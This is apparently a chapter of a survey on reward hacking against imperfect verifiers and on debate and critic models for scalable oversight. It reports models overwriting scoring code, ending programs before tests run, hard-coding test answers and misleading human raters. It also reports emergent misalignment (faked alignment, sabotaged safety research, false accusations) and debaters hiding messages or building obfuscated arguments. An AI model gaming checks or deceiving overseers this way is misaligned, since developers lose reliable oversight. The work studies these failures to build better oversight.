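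If the blind spot were 100 times smaller, the share of correct outputs would still fall below half, but not until round 149. The outcome depends more on whether the verifier accepts blind-spot errors at a higher rate than correct outputs. If it accepted every correct output too, the correct share would level off at about 95 percent.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes training mathematically as natural selection of this kind. Errors die out if the verifier accepts them less often than correct outputs, and take over if it accepts them more often. The toy verifier looks safe at first because it accepts only 6 percent of all errors. But by the third round, nearly all the remaining errors are in its blind spot, and the same verifier accepts 99 percent of them.

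Experiments on real models show the same difference between random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76 to 72 percent, although another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. In another study, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because cheating then earned less reward than answering correctly.

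### Answer keys and test suites

Answer keys and test suites take very little effort to use once someone has written them, but both produce errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example because a model wrote "0.5" where the key has "1/2". The rule-based checkers in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct mathematics answers on average, and 42 to 65 percent of correct answers to general science questions. They also can't detect whether a correct answer came from sound reasoning.

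Test suites more often accept wrong programs, because no set of tests covers every input. In one study, an automated attacker given repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

A model can also cheat without writing a plausible program. In one experiment, a small model that was allowed to overwrite its scoring code ended up cheating 99.9 percent of the time and solving about 1 percent of the tasks. Other models end the program before any test runs, or write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to fix a bug in a software package but instead installed a later version and read its source code.

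Weak tests don't always do this much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small model on 250 short programming tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.4 points. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faults in the tests. On new tasks, the two groups' success rates differed by only 0.2 points.

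The untrained model already produced the wrong programs, and they did not become more common during training. The toy case suggests this is because a correct program always passes the weak tests, so a wrong program that also passes has no advantage over it. Zhang's results cover only small models and 400 training steps. For a model that can edit its tests, cheating may well be easier than solving the task.

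### Learned models of human preference

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and it can misjudge answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how such errors grow. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized answers for a small model's score and checked how the large model scored them.

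One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one the small reward model rates highest. The large model's score then followed this formula:

true score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves from the model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the small model's errors reduce that rate. Scores are in standard deviations above the model's average answer. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 (invented values), the best of 10 answers scores 0.83, the best of 150 scores 1.00, and the best of 60,000 scores 0.66.

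Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which follows *d*(α − β ln *d*). Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance.

More data brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would increase the improvement by only about 41 percent. They also recommend letting a model move further from its original behavior only as the data grows, because too much optimization exploits the reward model's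 mistakes.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on its design. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that add a separate scoring component to a language model with ones that calculate the reward from the probability the language model gives an answer. The second type relied more on surface wording and often ranked answers less accurately after paraphrasing or translation.

### Convincing people without being right

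A reward model's mistakes do less harm if people can see that the resulting answers are bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward came from models of human judgment for the story questions, and from the two easiest tests for the programs, which roughly imitated how people checked code.

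Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the passage in front of them. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training made people more likely to approve the outputs but barely improved correctness. This table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, in percent:

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
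|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of judgments on this task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, model of general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

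However, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup had serious faults. The software cut stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 480. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

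Fluri and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas the original experiment found no improvement. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that real evaluators also have limited information. That is true, but a developer would normally try to give the model enough text to find the answer.

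The study is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but weak evidence that ordinary training with human feedback does so. The programming experiment had a milder version of this reward problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short.

### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model to judge each output. This takes at least one model call per output, but it works for tasks with no answer key, and developers can change the standard by rewriting the instructions. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's review, a language model accepted 34 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16 percent of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10 percent of correct ones.

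Some model judges accept outputs with no content, such as a lone colon or the phrase "Thought Process:", as correct answers. Such outputs fooled Llama-3-70B 81 percent of the time on average, but OpenAI's o1 only 6 percent. When researchers trained a model against a vulnerable judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

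These failures are at least easy to notice, but a stronger model can also learn to write full solutions that a weaker judge wrongly accepts, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. One study found that nine leading models shared so many errors that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

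### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also learn to misbehave in other ways. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models which learned to exploit the loopholes also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

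Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this on four openly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that cheating appeared consistently but wider misbehavior did not. Much of the increase in misbehavior came from one test, in which a model working as a trading assistant can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking the rules. One small model made the false accusation in 65 percent of trials after one training run and in 39 percent after another. The largest model showed little increase in misbehavior in the main experiment.

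Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misbehavior rose only in the runs where the model learned to cheat. Fixing the loopholes prevented the rise, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The second result suggests that the model had otherwise associated cheating with bad behavior in general.

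They then tried to teach the same message in advance with about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find loopholes. The model approved of cheating when asked, but after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had not read the documents. So a model's stated view of cheating does not reliably predict what it will learn from a faulty reward.

Cheating can also spread to other programming tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat did so on harder problems too, though less often. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that first training a model to follow a set of rules or values did not prevent it from learning to cheat.

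### Whether checkers can keep pace

According to Wei's verifier's law, tasks that are easy to verify are easy to train for, but training teaches a model to pass the check. In the toy case, three rounds of training with low-effort checks raised the share of correct outputs from 20 to 94 percent, and further training with such checks then lowered it. Wei's condition that the verdict closely tracks real quality has to hold for the outputs that training eventually produces, which developers can't fully test in advance.

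Developers can repair the checker as they find its errors. MiMo-V2.6's developers used an AI agent to search their training tasks for loopholes. They fixed the ones it found and repeated the search until the agent found no successful exploit in any of the tasks. This is encouraging, but the model in training may later find loopholes that the agent missed.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) shows how much work such repairs can take. Its developers audited their training tasks before starting, and still made 305 fixes to 114 collections of tasks and their checking code during training. Some tasks had revealed the names of hidden tests, and others had the correct solution in the project's history. Assuming each fix took three hours, the repairs would have taken 915 hours, or about 23 working weeks. That is a modest amount of work if the repaired tasks are then used in many training runs.

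A quick check before training can show which tasks to inspect first. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the tests can introduce new errors, though. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62 percent of the tests that language models wrote to close loopholes were defective and rejected the correct solution.

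For learned reward models, the usual remedy is to collect new human judgments during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula, but did not test, a prediction that using *k* successive reward models should raise the final score by β*d* ln *k*. Going from 8 to 16 would therefore help only as much as going from 1 to 2.

A checker also has to improve as the model does. One model judge in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. A checker is harder to fix when nobody can demonstrate its errors by running a test. To correct a judge that accepts persuasive but wrong essays, a person first has to notice that the essays are wrong, and may need another model's help to do so.

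## How debate cuts the judge's work

A person who can't find the errors in a model's persuasive essay may do better if a second model argues against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way. Two equally capable models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know much less than either model, decides which one gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes.

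"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a traveler on where to spend a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so the judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport, rather than compare everything about the two places.

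Debate is mainly a training method. After training, a developer can ask a model for its answer without running a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate either, because a reward model can judge in their place, though this risks reward hacking.

Debate works only if lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, which researchers have since tested in trials with people and models. Mathematical results show how much work debate could save the judge if the hypothesis holds, and for which kinds of argument the hypothesis can hold.

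### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 1 million. The correct answer is 78,498, but Alice claims it is 78,499. A judge working alone would have to test a million numbers to catch the error.

In a debate, Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 41,538 up to 500,000 and 36,960 above it. Alice's figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half whose figure is wrong. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do 20 additions and test whether one number is prime. If Alice had given the correct count, Bob would have had no false figure to pick.

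Doubling the range adds only one round of debate, so counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds. No computer could test that many numbers one by one.

### Questions without short certificates

Irving and colleagues show that debate with ideal play can settle any question in *PSPACE*. These are the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given enough time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes every question in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and most computer scientists believe it includes many others.

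Debate can settle harder questions than a single proof can because it lets someone object. In a seating puzzle, the question is whether a workable plan exists, so the plan is enough to prove a "yes". It is harder to prove that the first player can force a win at Go, even with a limit on the number of moves. There must be an opening move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to a win at the end of the game. No single list of moves proves this, because the win has to hold against every reply. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and a beginner can check that they followed the rules and count the score.

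This result assumes that the judge's computing power is limited but the debaters' is not. Perfect play on the hardest questions in PSPACE would probably take more computing power than anyone will ever have. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to show that an AI system trained by debate need not be limited by the judge's weakness.

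### Cross-examination

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) a judge must read from a debate to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Their main technique is *cross-examination*. Suppose the answer depends on a long computation in which each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. An "and" step, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debate then has three stages:

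1. Alice carries out the whole computation and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that number, then looks up Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it. If the result doesn't follow from them, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice has written 1 for an "and" step whose inputs are 1 and 0, the judge can see the error at once, without knowing what the computation is for. (Bob can also point out that her final step doesn't give the answer she is defending.)

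A wrong answer must come from at least one wrong step. Bob can find it by redoing the computation until his results differ from Alice's. If Alice made no mistakes, every step Bob could choose will pass the judge's check.

For a computation with *s* steps, the number that Bob gives is log₂ *s* bits long. The judge also reads three of Alice's bits, for a total of

log₂(*s*) + 3

The judge therefore has to read 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰, or 1,048,576), and about 33 bits for one with a thousand times as many. Without Bob, a judge who spent a minute on each of the million steps would need about 17,500 hours.

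The judge can even hand the work of judging to the debaters. If reaching a verdict takes a long calculation, Alice writes that calculation out too, and Bob looks for an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for every question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. This is close to the minimum, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million-bit question.

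These figures cover only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out a million steps, and Bob has to redo them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. The number of bits the judge reads also doesn't translate directly into hours of work. In a debate in ordinary language, the disputed step might be "this drug trial was properly randomized", which could take a specialist an afternoon to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would reduce the judge's work by a similar amount.

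The debaters' effort hardly matters for a computation of a million simple steps, because a computer can redo the steps almost instantly. But that effort becomes a serious problem when the full argument is too long for anyone to write out.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how an argument can become that long. An AI may have a short line of reasoning that another AI can follow, while the version a person could check is too long for any AI to produce. The debaters must then break the argument down as they go and show the judge only one path through it, as in the prime-counting example. Bob can choose the right path only if he knows which of Alice's claims are false.

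*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano ran practice debates between people about physics problems and found that the dishonest side could often build an *obfuscated argument*, which is a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Alice then divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies, and factoring a number this long is practically impossible. He has to guess, and Alice splits the range he picks into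 ten smaller ones. They repeat this until only one number is left, which almost certainly won't be a factor, so Alice will win.

To rule against Alice on the strength of Bob's test, the judge would need a proof that the test works, and Alice can say that this proof contains an error she can't find. The judge then has two long arguments, each of which may have a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano concede that Bob could probably get around this problem in this case by persuading the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

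They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion. Alice picks a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the ball speeds up". She asserts both that the ball speeds up and that, if it does, her conclusion follows. One of these assertions must be false, but Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether the ball speeds up. Alice can defend each assertion with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds, the argument contains 1,024 claims, only one of which has to be false.

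If Bob chooses at random, debate no longer reduces the judge's work. Only one debate in 1,024 will end at the false claim, so exposing it with 95 percent probability would take about 3,070 debates. Checking all 1,024 claims once would be less work. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find the flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or be one that fails only if it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

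### Asking for probabilities

One remedy is to require debaters to write out a complete argument, with everything a judge might need, even though the judge still checks very little of it. For a computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols of this kind in which the debater with the correct answer always has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing time.

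Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. In their protocol, first published in June 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, her reward grows with the size of the error. She can also get rewards along the way if his estimates in one round don't fit those in the round before.

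Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, it is probably true, and Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she then splits it into ten more subclaims and hides the flaw again, he is off by about one point. Her reward keeps shrinking, so hiding a flaw from both debaters no longer helps her.

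The same rule can make an honest Alice lose. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This denies her conclusion outright, yet the probability he gives any subclaim she picks is off by only ten percentage points. He gave the same answer to the obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases.

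An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where Alice should supply enough tests that her code would still seem likely to work even if Bob doubted what any single test proved. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. It allows more false rejections in order to avoid false acceptances, which is usually the safer choice when the claim is that an AI system's work can be trusted.

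The protocol's guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he has to keep adapting as hers changes. For *q* subclaims in a round, the bound on his work includes the factor 2³*^q*, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and about 1 billion for ten. The original proof also contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

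### Ruling out fragile arguments

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she says which ones are true. Bob can object that her argument is too *sensitive*, meaning that too few errors would overturn it. If he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

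Their example is a claim that a judge would accept if most of the published papers on a topic were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that two-thirds of them, or 66, meet this standard. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick any of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement. For any number of papers, the calculation is

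(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her. If just one of those 50 statements is false, she loses her majority, and a random check might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding the false one. To be certain, someone would have to check all 50. Bob can object to this argument without knowing whether any of the papers is flawed.

Li and colleagues use a measure of sensitivity called *fractional block sensitivity*. If an argument has sensitivity ρ and its conclusion is false, Bob can always choose among its subclaims in a way that gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. The sensitivity is at most 4 when Alice claims two-thirds of the papers and 50 when she claims 50 of 99. For arguments with a more complicated structure, Bob can use a standard optimization method to calculate the sensitivity and how often to pick each subclaim.

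The saving grows with each level. Suppose the standing of each paper depends on 99 pieces of evidence, and each piece of evidence depends on 99 observations. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgments. If the sensitivity is 4 at each of the three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false claim. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it.

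This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. The guarantee applies to every individual question, and an honest debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking the judge questions. Suppose the argument's sensitivity is ρ at each of *d* levels and every question at the bottom is different. A checker that errs with probability at most ε then needs at least

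(1 − 2ε) × ρ*^d*

judgments, even with the whole argument on view and an honest Bob to help. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5 percent error rate, this comes to at least 58 judgments, compared with about 190 for their protocol. Clever rules can't close the gap much further. Saving more would take some additional knowledge of how human judgments relate to one another, so that a protocol could predict some of them without asking.

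The limit matters most for claims that something has no flaws. If Alice argues that a 10,000-line program is safe because each line is safe, one bad line would refute her, so the sensitivity is 10,000. If she instead argues that the program is unsafe because line 4,012 contains a flaw, the sensitivity is 1, and the judge only has to check that line. Debate therefore doesn't remove the difference in effort between confirming one flaw and ruling out all of them.

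A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, because it fails if any step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work. Debaters would have to supply machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, and would debate only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This could work well for a question that separates neatly into these two kinds of claim. It would help less with a long chain of informal reasoning in which every step matters but nobody can write the steps in Lean.

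### Correct verdicts with a hidden message

Even if debate always led to the right verdict, it would not fully control what the judge comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater could prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge would reach the correct verdict but might also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody had debated who was at fault.

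A debater can often win in several ways and choose the one that serves some other aim. Holland and colleagues analyze a version of debate in which one debater, Alice, reports a probability at each step. She can nudge each report slightly up or down to encode a message. If each nudge is small enough, her opponent, Bob, has no grounds for a challenge and her chance of winning hardly changes, but over many steps the nudges add up to a clear signal. In their analysis, the information conveyed grows with the number of steps and with the square of the nudge, so a nudge half as large needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

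As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports as well as single ones. Averaging over 100 steps makes it possible to detect nudges about a tenth as large. The judge then has to check more of the debate, which offsets some of the reduction in the judge's work. The check also detects only a steady bias in one direction, and would not stop a debater from selecting which true evidence about a bridge to present.

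### What the judge has to get right

The guarantees for debate replace the human judge with an idealized one. They assume that the judge:

- answers the small question at the end of the debate correctly every time
- gives the same answer to that question however the debaters arrived at it
- can tell whether a set of subclaims, if true, would establish the claim they support
- can check a step that involves unfamiliar concepts
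- rules against a debater for one false statement, however appealing the debater's other points are.

Real judges may fail on any of these. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They think a judge might be able to check the logic of a step without knowing what its terms mean, but they expect readers to be uneasy about this. They also note that people often weigh several lines of evidence in ways they can't put into words. In the example of the 99 papers, everyone had agreed in advance to follow the majority. A real expert would give more weight to the better papers, and Alice and Bob might not be able to agree on how much.

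Small error rates can matter a great deal when a protocol repeats the debate many times. Suppose Alice is honest, and the judge wrongly sides with Bob in 2 percent of debates. Over 190 debates, Bob has about a 98 percent chance of winning at least one, so a rule that rejects Alice's claim after any loss would reject almost every true claim. If three judges voted on each final question and their errors were independent, the error rate per debate would fall to about 0.12 percent, but the rule would still reject about 20 percent of true claims.

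*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for such mistakes in a related method, in which a person reviews a single model's answer. The method's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. This is more realistic, but someone has to measure both rates for each use.

Mistaken verdicts can do further damage during training, because the debaters learn from them. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters don't know in advance what the judge will accept. They construct cases in which the debaters would give only *d* wrong answers with a perfect judge, but *k* mistaken verdicts lead to at least about *d* × *k* wrong answers. If *d* is 20, 50 mistaken verdicts could cause about 1,000 wrong answers. If a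 model instead learns directly from supplied answers, 50 of which are wrong, it need make only somewhat more than 50 errors. These are worst cases, and mistaken verdicts may do less damage in ordinary training.

Lechner and colleagues also note that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to learn it. In some of their examples, opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones do so after a few mistakes. But cooperation is hard to use for oversight, because an overseer can't assume that the debaters share the goal of finding the truth, as the cooperating debaters in these examples do. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but a judge who can't recognize honesty independently might reward two models that tell the same lie.

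## What experiments with critics and debaters found

Because real judges make mistakes, researchers have tested how much critics and debaters help them. In the simplest experiments, a single critic points out flaws in an answer, and a person checks them.

### Early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. People who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone, and took only slightly longer.

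The extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some of the summaries. Readers found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent with it. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73 percent for unassisted readers.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to judge answers with its ability to explain what was wrong with them. They took two of the model's summaries of the same text and kept the one the model considered less likely to be flawed. Then they chose again, this time keeping the summary whose critique pointed to flaws that a person judged less serious. Both methods beat picking at random, but choosing by the model's own judgment gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques. The difference was about the same for larger models.

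One explanation is that the models detected flaws that they did not put into words. This would limit their use in oversight, because a person can't check a verdict that comes without an explanation. The models may also have relied on clues such as writing style, which reveal no particular flaw. On addition problems and reading comprehension questions, choosing by critique worked better.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and kept a record of the changes. They then rated critiques of the altered code, partly on whether each critique caught the inserted bug. The raters could check the critiques against the records, so they did not have to find the bugs themselves.

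Human reviewers caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the human reviews being shorter, and secondarily to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. When ChatGPT had made the errors, raters preferred a model-written critique to a human one 63 percent of the time.

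The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone, and they reported fewer invented ones.

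Another test used ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second reviewer agreed that it was serious 24 percent of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of "flawless" answers. A reviewer would need to read about four flagged answers to find each serious problem, compared with about 17 answers without critiques.

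Both experiments used models that are now far out of date and tested them on short tasks. People needed at most ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. Neither experiment measured whether a model trained on the improved reviews would behave better.

### Critics since 2025

Critics can also be too lenient. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that had only imitated example critiques approved 98.8 percent of correct answers but caught just 11.4 percent of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 55.1 percent, barely above the 50 percent it would have scored by approving everything. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, but not accurate critiques, raised the share of wrong answers it caught to only 21.2 percent. When the researchers also rewarded accurate critiques, the share of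 answers the model rejected rose from 4 to 21 percent, closer to the 29 percent that were wrong.

*Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic in two stages. The critic first learns to tell good answers from bad ones, and then to give feedback that helps another model improve its answer, without losing the first skill. The researchers report that critics trained this way also worked on kinds of tasks that were not in their training.

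A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticizes. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticizes a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. The researchers keep a critique for training only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. This filter removes misleading critiques, but it requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so the method can't show that weak critics would help with work nobody knows how to check.

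Extra information doesn't always improve a person's judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging answers from an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one of its two studies, participants researched GPT-4's claims online, and some also received research guidance from GPT-4. The researchers concluded that it is hard to meaningfully help people who have already seen such a system's answer.

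### Debates up to 2024

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. In later trials, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. Using this setup in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between people helped judges more than a single adviser did, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped both human and AI judges, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The benefit shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so much of it may come from debaters finding the relevant passage. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters in a 2024 study, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

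### Debates in front of 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on facts most people don't know. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research.

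Each participant chose between two opposing statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. A full-length debate took about three minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Roughly half the participants in each group started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

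The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. In another group, a single adviser argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the participant's questions. Accuracy in that group did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

These results support debate less strongly than they first appear to. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the adviser group 80, so correct answers in the debate group rose from 38 to 53. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, but with so few people, a rough 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 6 points behind to 24 points ahead.

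People who had read a debate still chose wrongly between two statements 42 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues pooled this group with another that also discussed the debate after reading it. Accuracy in the pooled group was 61.3 percent overall, but 75 percent when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28 percent of the verdicts met that threshold, so an overseer who relied on it would need another way to settle the rest.

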